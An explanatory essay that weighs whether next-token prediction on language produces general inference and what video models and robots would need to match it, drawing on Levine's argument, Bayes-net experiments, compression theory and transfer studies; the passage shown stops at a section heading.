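# Is next-token prediction on language a route to general inference, and what would video models and robots need to match it?

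## What next-token prediction does and what "general inference" means

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on very large collections of text. For most of its training, it receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every possible next piece of text, or token. This is next-token prediction. Networks trained this way turned out to be able to translate, write programs and pick up a rule from a handful of examples. In November 2026, a mathematician working with one of them proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

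Researchers disagree about why training on a task as narrow as next-token prediction produces such broad abilities. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (Breslow, Mishra et al., 2025) reduces the disagreement to two hypotheses. The first is that human language has distinctive properties that foster the ability to infer patterns from examples. The second is that any sufficiently structured data would do the same for a large enough model, and language is just plentiful and easy for people to read. If the first is right, video models and robots will need something that text supplies and their own data lack. If the second is right, a large enough network that predicts video should learn to solve physical problems much as language models solve verbal ones.

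### Tokens, the chain rule and the loss

A token is a unit of text from a fixed list: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a digit, a punctuation mark. Current lists run to roughly 100,000 or 200,000 entries. Write a passage of T tokens as x_1, …, x_T. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of the whole passage into one factor per token:

p(x) = p(x_1) · p(x_2 | x_1) · … · p(x_T | x_1 … x_{T−1}) = ∏ p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1})

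The rule is exact, so a model with the right probability for every next token would have the right probability for every passage, including every passage that consists of a question and its answer.

A language model is scored by converting the probability it gave to the token that actually came next into bits. This quantity is the token's surprisal, which *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) gives in its standard form as −log2 p(x_t | x_1 … x_{t−1}). A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of one bit, and a token with probability 1/8 has a surprisal of three. The cross-entropy loss is the average surprisal over the passage. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The example below uses the same sentence, counts each word as one token, and uses probabilities invented here to keep the arithmetic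 simple.

| Next token | Text so far | Probability | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | (nothing) | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| really | I | 1/32 | 5 bits |
| like | I really | 1/4 | 2 bits |
| chocolate | I really like | 1/128 | 7 bits |

The four probabilities multiply to 1/262,144, the surprisals add up to 18 bits, and the loss is 18/4 = 4.5 bits per token. Published figures often use the natural logarithm, which gives about 3.12 instead of 4.5; dividing by 0.693 converts back to bits. Perplexity, another common measure, is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Here it is 2^4.5, or about 23, so the model's uncertainty was on average equal to that of a uniform choice among 23 tokens. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that came next more probable. If the probability of "chocolate" rises to 1/32, its surprisal drops to 5 bits and the loss to 4.

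As Greene notes, a passage's summed surprisal, in bits, is the shortest length to which anyone with the same model could losslessly compress it, and existing coding methods come within a couple of bits of that length on long sequences. Prediction and compression are thus the same problem. Building on this, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

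### Why a lower loss can demand inference

Spelling, grammar and stock phrases account for the first big reductions in loss, and a model can learn them without anything we would call reasoning. Some tokens remain hard to predict after that. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known example in a 2023 conversation, transcribed in Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). On the last page of a detective novel, the detective announces the culprit, and the next word is a name. If there are five suspects, a model that has learned only the style of such books can do no better than give each a probability of 1/5, for a loss of 2.3 bits. A model that has put the clues together might give the right name a probability of 0.95, which reduces the loss to less than a tenth of a bit.

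Sums are a clearer example, because knowing the style of the text doesn't help to predict the answer. Suppose the text is "4817 + 2695 =" and each digit is a token. The continuation is 7512. A model that has learned only that a four-digit number tends to follow has a loss of about 13 bits on the answer, while a model that adds correctly has almost none. Memorising a table of answers isn't practical, since there are 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers and few of them will appear in the training text. The model also has to write the answer from left to right, although carries move from right to left. The first digit is 7 rather than 6 because of a carry that starts in the units and passes through the tens and hundreds, so the network has to work out the carries before it outputs any digits.

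"Next-token" describes what the network outputs and what training scores, but it doesn't limit how far ahead the network can compute. Anthropic's 2025 post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reports that when the company's model Claude writes rhyming verse, it selects the last word of a line first and then writes the rest of the line to lead to it. Models learn such strategies in training without anyone programming them, and Anthropic concedes that it does not understand how models do most of what they do. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever recalls an early and much simpler case, in which OpenAI trained a small network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and one unit came to track whether the review was favourable.

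There are two reasons for caution. First, the incentive to infer is tiny. At 3 bits per token, the total loss on a 100,000-token novel is 300,000 bits, and naming the murderer correctly saves about two of them, less than one part in 100,000. Inference reduces the loss appreciably only because a huge corpus contains a great many places where it saves a bit or two, and a model can reach a respectable average without it. Second, memory can reduce the loss as much as reasoning does. If the training text included a review that gave away the ending, a model could name the murderer with full confidence and no grasp of the clues. A low loss on familiar material is therefore weak evidence of inference, and a useful test needs cases that the training data could not have contained.

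### General inference, defined so that language is optional

General inference here means working out a rule or an answer from the evidence at hand and applying it to a case the model was not trained on. It does not require words. Breslow and colleagues give a precise version that can be tested on any model that continues sequences. Let f be a hidden rule that turns each input into one output. The model receives n examples, (x_1, f(x_1)), …, (x_n, f(x_n)), and then a new input x that is not among them. It succeeds if its continuation equals f(x).

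Breslow and colleagues use 100 different rules for transforming strings of eight binary digits. Suppose the first example is 11100000 → 00000111. The rule could be "reverse the string" or "move the first three digits to the end". A second example, 10110000 → 00001101, rules out moving the first three digits, which would have given 10000101. Reversing the new input 11001000 then gives the answer, 00010011. On every trial, they replace 0 and 1 with randomly chosen symbols, using digits for a language model and the letters of DNA bases for a model of genomes. The random symbols keep a model from relying on memorised associations. The number of rules matters for calling the inference "general", because a system that can only reverse strings has learned just one rule.

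In-context learning is improvement at a task from examples in the input, with no change to the model's weights. It is the easiest form of general inference to measure, because one can add examples one at a time and track the accuracy. In zero-shot performance, the model attempts a task, or works in a place, with no examples of it in the input and no training on it. Forecasting the next values of an unfamiliar series of measurements is zero-shot prediction. Breslow and colleagues distinguish this from what they test, because the input doesn't show the model a transformation to infer.

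A model may handle a held-out input with a rule it learned in training. The string 11001000 may be new to a language model, but string reversal is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the examples may only help the model select an operation it already has. Selecting the right operation from two examples is still inference, but a more modest kind than constructing an operation that no training text described.

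### Four kinds of novelty

In robotics, "generalisation" has an even wider range of meanings. Suppose researchers record a robot loading cups and plates into dishwashers in fifty homes, train a model on the recordings, and report that it generalises. They could mean any of four things.

- New place: the robot works in a fifty-first home, from which nobody collected any data (an unseen environment). The light, the layout and the height of the worktop differ, but the movements are much like the recorded ones.
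- New object: the kitchen may be familiar, but the robot has to pick up a colander, or a glass of a shape that occurs nowhere in the recordings.
- New task: the required motion or goal is absent from the training data (an unseen task). Unscrewing the lid of a jar would count here, and loading one more kind of cup would not.
- New robot body: the job stays the same and the machine changes. A command that brought the old arm to the plate may send an arm with longer segments straight past it.

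Success with one of these kinds of novelty is weak evidence of success with the others. They also tend to occur together, since an unfamiliar kitchen usually contains unfamiliar crockery. "Zero-shot" can accurately describe any of them, so a result is hard to interpret unless it is clear exactly what was new. An unseen task is the most informative here because it comes closest to the hidden-rule test, whereas a robot can often handle an unseen kitchen by recognising the dishwasher and repeating what it knows. Language models also encounter unfamiliar documents, words and tasks, but nothing really equivalent to a new body, because their only action is to output a token from a fixed list.

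### The stages of training

Next-token prediction is the first and by far the broadest stage of training a modern language model. Developers call this stage pretraining and its product a base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers then usually train it on examples of good answers. After that comes reward training, also called reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

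Accounts of the later stages have shifted. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever says that the second stage teaches no new knowledge and only communicates how the model should behave. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems and writing code among the things that stage teaches.

The strongest language models of 2026 have been through every one of these stages, so their results do not measure next-token prediction alone. OpenAI's record of its base models shows that results can improve considerably while next-token prediction barely does. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, reports that the loss on a fixed sample of unseen code fell by only about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026,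 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later training and from the move to models that reason at length before answering. The sample of code is small, and OpenAI changed its token list along the way, so the flat stretch may be partly an artefact.

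Data on open-weight models, which anyone can download, support the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov (2026) compares models whose base versions predict text equally well. He finds that their scores on a combined capability index still rise over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. He is unsure whether the figure applies to leading companies' closed models. Even so, the evidence suggests that prediction still matters but doesn't account for everything a 2026 model can do.

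These models' abilities are easiest to judge in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a machine can verify. Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche* that every Lean proof must pass a small trusted program called the kernel, and that users are urged to run independent checkers too, in case one program has a bug. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities confirmed in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the code proves the hypothesis as their shared library states it, and that several independent checkers accept the proof.

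A second case shows that people still need to judge whether a machine-checked theorem establishes the announced result. OpenAI sent a committee of five outside experts a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee found that the original theorem was slightly too weak to establish that result. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

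No model can have recalled either proof from its training text, because neither existed yet. This is general inference by any reasonable standard, though the models had help. Alpöge guided Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt, according to press coverage summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). In the same coverage, a number theorist says the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, all of which people had written down.

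### Frames, sensor readings and movements

The chain rule applies to any sequence, not just words. If x_t is a frame of video, the same product describes a model that predicts the next frame. If x_t is a reading from a force sensor in a robot's wrist, the model predicts the next reading. It can also be a command that moves the robot. If people steer a robot by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the commands, a model can learn to predict the next command, and sending its predictions to the motors makes the robot act.

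A language model can list a probability for every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible video frame, because a single high-definition frame holds more than six million colour values. Developers therefore compress video into smaller codes before predicting it, and many video generators refine a whole clip from random noise instead of working frame by frame. The engineering is very different, but the aim is still to give high probability to what really happens next.

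At first glance, video should be a better source of training data than text. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever says that networks trained only on text still place red closer to orange than to blue, and he infers that information about the visible world slowly makes its way into text. He describes an exchange rate between the two sources, in which something that takes trillions of words to learn from text might take much less data to learn from vision. When asked, he also says that a model could learn the physics of moving bodies from video alone.

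In 2024, Yang, Walker and colleagues observed in *Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* that text and video are both abundant on the internet and can both be used to train models by prediction, yet language models had changed practical work while video generation had stayed largely within media and entertainment. The first systems to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields came from training on text, which describes the physical world only second-hand. A shortage of video cannot explain this, and neither can the training objective, which is much the same for text and video.

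## The view that language works because people have already done the inference

On this view, predicting text leads to general inference because people did much of the inferring before they wrote. Almost every sentence in a training corpus was written by someone who noticed something, put it into words and often drew a conclusion, whereas a camera fixed to a wall only records light.

### Levine's argument

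Sergey Levine, a Berkeley roboticist and co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave the best-known version of this view in a June 2025 essay, *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. He compares language models to Plato's prisoners, who know objects only by their shadows on a cave wall. The models learn about the world only through text, which is something like the shadow of human thinking.

The Hacker News user latentnumber (2025) posted the two passages that contain Levine's argument. Levine suggests that a language model may acquire its abilities by observing human minds through what people write and copying how those minds function. Training would then be a very indirect kind of brain scan, and its success would be poor evidence about how anything learns from the world itself. Levine offers this as an alternative to the conclusion that minds learn in a way similar to next-token prediction. People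 might draw that conclusion because next-token prediction is a simple algorithm, models trained with it can do many of the things that minds do, and in science we tend to suppose that a theory is right when it is simple and predicts a great deal.

He uses this to explain why video prediction has lagged. Researchers hoped that a model trained on video would form its own representations of the physical world, as people do through experience. A representation is the internal code a mind or network uses to describe what it perceives, for instance as a full cup near the edge of a table instead of a patch of white pixels. People learn to form such descriptions by a process nobody has fully identified. In Levine's account, language models skipped that process and copied some of its results.

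The sentence "The glass slid off because the table was tilted" picks out two objects, one property and a cause in nine words. Ten seconds of high-definition video of the same accident contain nearly two billion colour values, most of which describe the curtains, the wallpaper and the reflections in the glass. The video also records the tilt of the table, but the model has to learn that the tilt matters.

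In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Levine makes the same point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel with the example of a camera pointed out of the window at clouds, water, cars and people. A model could predict the scene better by studying how crowds behave or how ice particles form in clouds, and either subject could take decades. The prediction task does not indicate which is worth the effort. The scoring can even favour the wrong one, because a pedestrian's decision to cross the road alters few pixels, whereas ripples on the water alter thousands in every frame. Levine says that with text, people have already reduced the scene to the parts they care about.

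Researchers at Meta and New York University draw nearly the opposite lesson from Plato's cave. The Decoder reports that they call text a lossy compression of reality and want models to learn from images and video as well, so that models learn from the objects and not only their shadows. Both sides agree that text leaves out most of the world, but Levine argues that people selected what to keep, and that what they kept was useful for thinking.

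### Language models as a cultural technology

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reached a related position from the social sciences in *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025). They compare large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one number. They reject the view that large models are intelligent agents.

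Words condense in the same way. People use "fever" to name one of the many quantities they could measure in a patient, and they treat it as the same thing in every patient. Once the word exists, a textbook can connect fever with infection in a single line. A model trained on the textbook is given the concept and only has to learn what it is connected to, while a model trained on thermal video of a hospital ward would have to discover the concept first. *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026) includes, among three stories about intelligence, the folk tale of stone soup, in which strangers offer to make soup from a stone and the villagers end up supplying all the real ingredients. The training algorithm can be compared to the stone, and the corpus to the ingredients the villagers brought.

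The two accounts differ on how much a model takes from its sources. A library gives its users access to other people's conclusions but cannot produce new ones. Levine makes the stronger claim that the model also copies some of the thinking. For that to be true, text must preserve ways of reaching a conclusion, and a predictor must be able to learn them.

### Why intermediate steps help

Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, examine what text would have to be like for this to work. Thinking a problem through brings in no new data, yet it often improves the answer. They explain this by the fact that training data are local, meaning that things that strongly influence one another tend to appear together and other things do not. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but the page on France is unlikely to give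 the climate of the capital. A model asked about the climate of France's capital is more likely to answer correctly if it first writes that the capital is Paris.

In symbols, suppose a model has often seen A with B and B with C, but never A with C. If A affects C only through B, then

P(C | A) = Σ_B P(C | B) · P(B | A)

In an example with invented numbers, A is 1 half the time, and B equals A in 90% of cases. C is 1 with probability 0.8 when B is 1, and with probability 0.1 when B is 0. If A is 1, reasoning through B gives the correct probability that C is 1, which is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. Overall, C is 1 in 45% of cases, and when a model that has never seen A and C together has to answer immediately, its estimate tends towards that figure.

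Prystawski and colleagues prove that steps help in the simplest case, a chain of variables in which every training sample shows two neighbours. They add a term to the usual loss that pulls each estimate towards an even spread over the possible values. For neighbours, the model with the lowest loss then outputs a blend of the true probability and the even spread. For any other pair it has no evidence, so it outputs the even spread. If the blend is nine parts truth at every link, two links preserve 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the truth, and the remaining bias is 19% of the direct answer's. After ten links the bias is about 65% of the direct answer's, so reasoning still wins, but by less. (The proof also assumes probability tables whose rows and columns each add up to one.)

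Their experiments used Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with a table of probabilities for how each variable depends on the ones that point to it. Each net had 100 variables, each either 0 or 1, and 100 random links. In each net they chose 25 pairs of variables that were not neighbours but were still highly informative about each other, and never put both variables of a pair in the same training sample. They generated 100 nets and kept the ten in which these held-out pairs were most strongly related.

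They drew a million training samples from each net and wrote them as lines of text such as "X42=1". To make a sample, they picked a variable at random, took all the variables within a certain number of links of it, dropped each with probability 0.2 and listed the rest in random order. They then trained a small language model with about 33 million weights from scratch on the samples, by next-token prediction.

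In the test, the model received the value of one variable from a held-out pair and had to estimate the probability of the other. It did this in three ways:

- Direct prediction: the model gave the probability at once.
- Scaffolded generation: the researchers listed the relevant variables in between, and the model filled in their values before it answered.
- Free generation: the model chose the intermediate variables itself and kept writing lines until it came to the target.

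For the two methods with intermediate steps, they averaged the results of ten runs. They also trained models on two other kinds of data for comparison. The first, fully observed samples, contained almost every variable in the net. The second, samples with the wrong neighbourhoods, took their values from one net but grouped the variables according to another, so which variables appeared together had little to do with which ones influenced each other.

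| Training samples | Squared error of direct answers, pairs seen together in training | Self-chosen steps that captured the whole influence | Did steps help on held-out pairs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local neighbourhoods | 0.004 | 70% | Yes, clearly |
| Fully observed | 0.013 | 69% | Hardly |
| Wrong neighbourhoods | 0.052 | 34% | Not reliably |

With local samples, free and scaffolded generation did about equally well on the held-out pairs, and both clearly beat direct prediction. Filling in irrelevant variables did not help. Models trained on fully observed samples found suitable steps nearly as often as those trained on local samples, but probably only because they wrote out so many variables. Models trained on the wrong neighbourhoods never learned reliable links between variables, so they had none to chain together.

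Local data also reduced the amount of training needed. Free generation after about 200 million tokens of local samples was as accurate as direct prediction after about 650 million tokens of full samples, even though the full samples in this comparison included the tested pairs. With more training, direct prediction on the full samples could overtake free generation on the local ones.

These data contained no written reasoning. The variables came in random order, and the models still learned to generate useful steps, so steps can help even when the training text has no worked solutions. Worked solutions should help more. A page of algebra puts each line next to the one it depends on, leaves out what is irrelevant, and orders the steps so that they lead to the answer. Prystawski and colleagues did not test ordered samples, so the benefit of ordering is an inference from their results.

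Their setup also helps the model a lot by naming every variable, so the model can write "X17=0" and continue from there. A video model usually has no single symbol for "the lid is locked" that it could output and build on. But text is not the only local data. Prystawski and colleagues point out that human experience is local too, because we see and hear what is near us, and the same is true of a camera. The problem with video may be that a cloud and a pedestrian can appear together in every frame without influencing each other, as in the samples with the wrong neighbourhoods. It is still unclear how much ordinary video resembles those samples.

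### Procedures in the training text

Real training corpora are much messier than Bayes nets. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents that shape a language model's reasoning. They gave two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, factual questions and three simple kinds of mathematical problem. They then estimated how strongly each document in 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining text had influenced each answer.

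The answers to factual questions relied on mostly separate sets of documents, as one would expect if the model had to read each fact somewhere. For the mathematical problems, a document that influenced one answer often had a similar influence on the answers to other problems of the same kind with different numbers. A document that merely contained one of the answers could not do that. Ruis and colleagues found that the most influential documents often showed how to get a solution with a formula or code.

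This is the most direct support for the idea that models take methods from text as well as conclusions. However, it covers only simple mathematics and two models that are small by today's standards, and the estimates of influence are approximate. It also doesn't show that the methods have to come from people's writing. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned from sequences generated by simple algorithms. Different kinds of sequence improved different reasoning skills. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) extends this to larger models, where a short warm-up on such abstract data improved later training on language, code and mathematics. People chose the algorithms, but the data contained no human explanations. If a program can supply some of what Ruis and colleagues found in documents, models may benefit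 from examples of procedures in general, and human writing is one rich source of them.

### Objections

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argue in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024) that people do not think in language. The brain regions that process sentences are largely inactive while people do sums or solve logic puzzles, and some people who have lost nearly all their language to brain damage can still do both. Text can still record this thinking for a model to copy, just as chess notation can record a game even if the players do not think in notation.

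The objection does show that the written record has gaps. People write to inform, so they leave out what every reader knows, and they do some things without using words at all. They rarely write down how hard to grip an egg, for example. Levine reminds Patel of Moravec's paradox, the observation that picking things up is harder for machines than chess or calculus. One explanation, on the view discussed here, is that mathematicians have to write down their steps, whereas people don't have to describe how they pick things up.

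A more serious difficulty is that a model cannot have copied a proof that did not yet exist, such as the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge made with Claude in 2026. But it could have copied the methods and combined them in new ways. Levine tells Patel that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which dictionaries use to show how single words are pronounced. The model has probably never seen a recipe written that way, but it has seen both recipes and the alphabet. A long proof may consist of many such combinations. Copying alone still doesn't explain how the mathematician or the model finds the right combination among an enormous number of wrong ones.

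Part of the explanation is that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. Someone can write "8633 = 89 × 97" after multiplying 89 by 97, but a model reading from left to right sees 8633 first and has to find the factors. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2023, using a list of products and their prime factors. The training objective doesn't limit a model to the level of the people who wrote the text. According to *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025), models are now much more accurate than people at guessing the next word, although two of the advantages it identifies are better memory for the training text and for earlier words in the passage, neither of which is inference.

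Reward training, in which a model learns from its own attempts, takes language models further beyond reproducing human thought. The claim that they only reproduce it is therefore false, but the weaker claim that human writing gave them the concepts and methods they started with still holds.

People also disagree about why models resemble humans. The physicist Sean Carroll, in his introduction to Mindscape's *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins* (2026), says there is now evidence that language models have somehow rediscovered human modes of thinking. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 424*, reports research from Berlin and Osnabrück in which models' internal representations increasingly correspond to those of humans. Levine's account predicts this resemblance, but so does the rival idea that any good predictor ends up with similar concepts because the world has that structure.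 Clark extends the finding to large generative models in general. If models that never learned from text showed the same resemblance, copying from human text would be the worse explanation.

### What the view predicts

If models need people to have done the inference already, a model trained on raw video should keep improving at rendering water, cloth and shadows without getting much better at working out an unfamiliar rule. Yang and colleagues (2024) expected the opposite. They argued that video holds information about the physical world that is hard to put into words, and that it could serve as a common medium for practical decisions, much as text does. *Video Models Start to Solve Chess, Maze, Sudoku, Mental Rotation* (2025) offers some evidence for their view, reporting that video models have begun to solve mazes and Sudoku.

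Such results would count more heavily against the view if people had not shaped the training video. In most internet video, somebody chose what to film, pointed the camera at it and cut out the dull parts, and many video generators also learn from written captions. A defender of the view can therefore always point to a human contribution in the data. Footage from fixed cameras, with no captions or editing, would make a fairer test. If a model trained only on such footage could infer a hidden rule from a few examples, that would be strong evidence against the view.

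If the view is right, recordings of people doing things on purpose should also teach a model more than the same amount of aimless footage. A cook looks at the pan, reaches for the salt and ignores the wallpaper, so her behaviour shows which parts of the kitchen matter. Levine expects a robot's own goals to have a similar effect on what it learns. He asks Patel to imagine spending a year watching recordings of all kinds of sport and only then being told to play tennis. Someone who knew from the start that they would have to play tennis would have watched very differently.

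By 2026 Levine had shifted his emphasis from language to prior knowledge more broadly. In the interview translated in 机器之心's *宇树风波后，具身智能还值得相信吗？* (2026), he recalls a Google project that filled a conference room with robot arms and had them grasp objects repeatedly, with no prior knowledge. The robots learned to pick up all kinds of things, but the skill was a poor basis for learning anything more complicated. Levine now thinks that robots need prior knowledge and that language is only one source of it, since people and animals also learn by watching others. Companies have begun to act on a similar idea. 机器之心 also reports that the robot maker Figure has gathered over 16 million videos of people carrying out tasks.

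A silent recording omits most of the reasoning behind what people do. It shows a cook adding salt, but not that an hour earlier she had imagined how the sauce would taste and decided to hold some back. On this view, a model should learn more from recordings in which people explain what they are doing and why than from the same recordings with the sound removed. Researchers could test this by training two otherwise identical models, one on each version, and giving both models tasks that appear in neither version.

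## The view that large-scale prediction works on any structured data

If language plays no special part, a large network that learns to predict DNA, sensor readings or video should also learn to work out rules and apply them to new cases. On this view, the data only has to come from an orderly process, because learning how that process works helps the network predict better.

People who hold this view can mean three things. The weakest claim is that training by prediction will find structure in any data that has some. A stronger claim is that networks trained on different data come to represent the world in similar ways. The strongest is that a network trained on video would become as good at general inference as one trained on text. None of these claims implies the next. A network could forecast the weather accurately with internal representations that have nothing in common with a language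 model's, and two networks could both represent a glass as similar to a cup even though only one of them can do algebra.

### Prediction as compression

The theoretical case for the method starts from compression. A sequence's total surprisal, −log2 p(x), is also roughly the number of bits needed to store the sequence with the model's help. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual technique, arithmetic coding, step by step. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into one piece for each possible token, as wide as that token's probability. It keeps the piece for the actual next token, divides that piece in proportion to the model's next set of probabilities, and repeats this until the sequence ends. For the earlier example, "I really like chocolate", the final piece is 1/262,144 wide, and writing down a number inside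 it takes about 18 bits, plus one or two for rounding. A receiver with the same model can repeat the divisions to recover the words. A better model gives the actual tokens higher probabilities, so the final piece is wider and takes fewer bits to identify.

Structured data often have a description far shorter than the data, and finding it can mean finding the process that produced them. For example, a rule might update a row of 1,000 cells, each 0 or 1, by setting each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. A thousand successive rows contain a million digits, which look like noise for some rules. Storing them takes a million bits if a model uses only the fact that zeros and ones are equally common, but a model that includes the rule needs only 1,000 bits for the first row and eight for the rule, one for each combination of values that three cells can have.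 The same argument applies to any digits produced by a simple rule, whether or not they represent words.

In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff took this idea to its limit and defined an ideal predictor:

S(x_1 … x_n) = Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · q(x_1 … x_n)

Here q runs over every predictor that someone could write in a chosen programming language, ℓ(q) is the length of its program in bits, and q(x_1 … x_n) is the probability it gives to the sequence. Every predictor contributes, but each extra bit of program halves its weight. The whole sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so for every q,

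−log2 S(x_1 … x_n) ≤ −log2 q(x_1 … x_n) + ℓ(q)

The total loss of Solomonoff's predictor, in bits, exceeds that of any rival program by at most the length of that program, however long the sequence. If the best program for some data is 10,000 bits long, the excess loss over a million tokens averages at most 0.01 bits per token. The guarantee is the same for text, video and DNA.

It does not carry over directly to a real network. No computer can evaluate the sum, because some programs run for ever and there is no general way to tell which ones. A trained network is a single predictor of fixed size that does limited computation per token, so it cannot implement many of the programs in the sum. Most language models are transformers, and Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) note in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that every level of the Chomsky hierarchy, a standard ranking of formal languages by complexity,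 contains some languages that transformers cannot recognise. Training also adjusts the weights in small steps, and it may settle on a poor solution even when the network could represent a better one.

Even the ideal predictor may waste up to ℓ(q) bits. Suppose the best program for an archive of video is ten million bits long, and one physical rule in that program saves 5,000 bits over the whole archive. A predictor could stay within the guarantee without learning the rule. Compression therefore gives good reason to expect a network to learn structure that saves many bits, but much less reason to expect it to learn structure that saves few. In Levine's example of a camera pointed out of the window, there is more reason to expect the network to learn to predict the ripples on the water than the pedestrian's decision to cross the road.

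### A language model that compressed images and speech

In 2023, Delétang and colleagues tested whether language models could compress data other than text. The largest model they tested was Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, trained on websites, books and code. They took a gigabyte of small grey-scale patches from photographs and a gigabyte of recorded English speech, cut both into pieces of 2,048 bytes, and compressed the pieces with an arithmetic coder that used the model's predictions. They compared the results with those of the general-purpose compressor gzip, the image format PNG and the audio format FLAC.

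The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. For gzip, PNG and FLAC it gives the better of two runs, one on the whole file and one on the short pieces.

| Compressor | Wikipedia text | Image patches | Speech | Random data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 68.6 | 36.4 | 100.0 |
| PNG | 42.9 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 100.0 |
| FLAC | 88.9 | 60.9 | 30.3 | 107.2 |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia (3.2 million weights) | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 224.0 |
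| Chinchilla (70 billion weights) | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla beat PNG on images and FLAC on sound, although it was trained almost entirely on text. The paper's abstract gives better figures, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech, but the ranking is the same. Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so it had to learn the regularities of each piece of data while processing it, which is in-context learning. The small transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

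These figures leave out the size of the model. Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, so including it would make a "compressed" gigabyte about 140 times as large as the original. Leaving it out matters little for judging what the model learned, but Chinchilla's size makes it impractical for storing photographs.

The result suggests that Chinchilla learned something from text that was not specific to text. It is harder to judge how much, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, and a model can save a lot of space by using that pattern without recognising any objects. The experiment also provides little evidence about what a network would learn from images alone. Someone who thinks that language is special can accept these figures and reply that the model learned to look for patterns from text.

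### From text to other data

In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) tested a language model on tasks other than compression. They froze nearly all the weights of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and trained only the input and output layers and a few settings for scale and position, together less than 0.1% of the network. The tasks included evaluating nested lists of operations, classifying small photographs and identifying how a protein folds. As controls, they did the same with a frozen network of random weights and with one pretrained on images.

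| Frozen network | List operations | Photographs (ten classes) | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on language | 38.4% | 68.2% | 12.7% |
| Pretrained on images | 37.4% | 72.5% | 7.5% |
| Random weights | 34.3% | 61.7% | 9.3% |

Language training helped on all three tasks, but the random network achieved most of the same performance without it, so the transformer's design accounts for much of the result. Image training was about as useful as language training for the lists, better for photographs and worse for proteins. This is roughly what we would expect if language were one of several good sources of structure.

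Lu and colleagues' strongest claim, that the frozen models did as well as networks trained in full, did not hold up. Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug*, traced the original finding to untuned learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). With tuned rates, language-trained transformers still matched or beat networks trained from scratch on every task, but only when the researchers trained the whole network. Language training therefore gives a network a useful starting point for other data, but its weights still have to change.

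### From synthetic data to text

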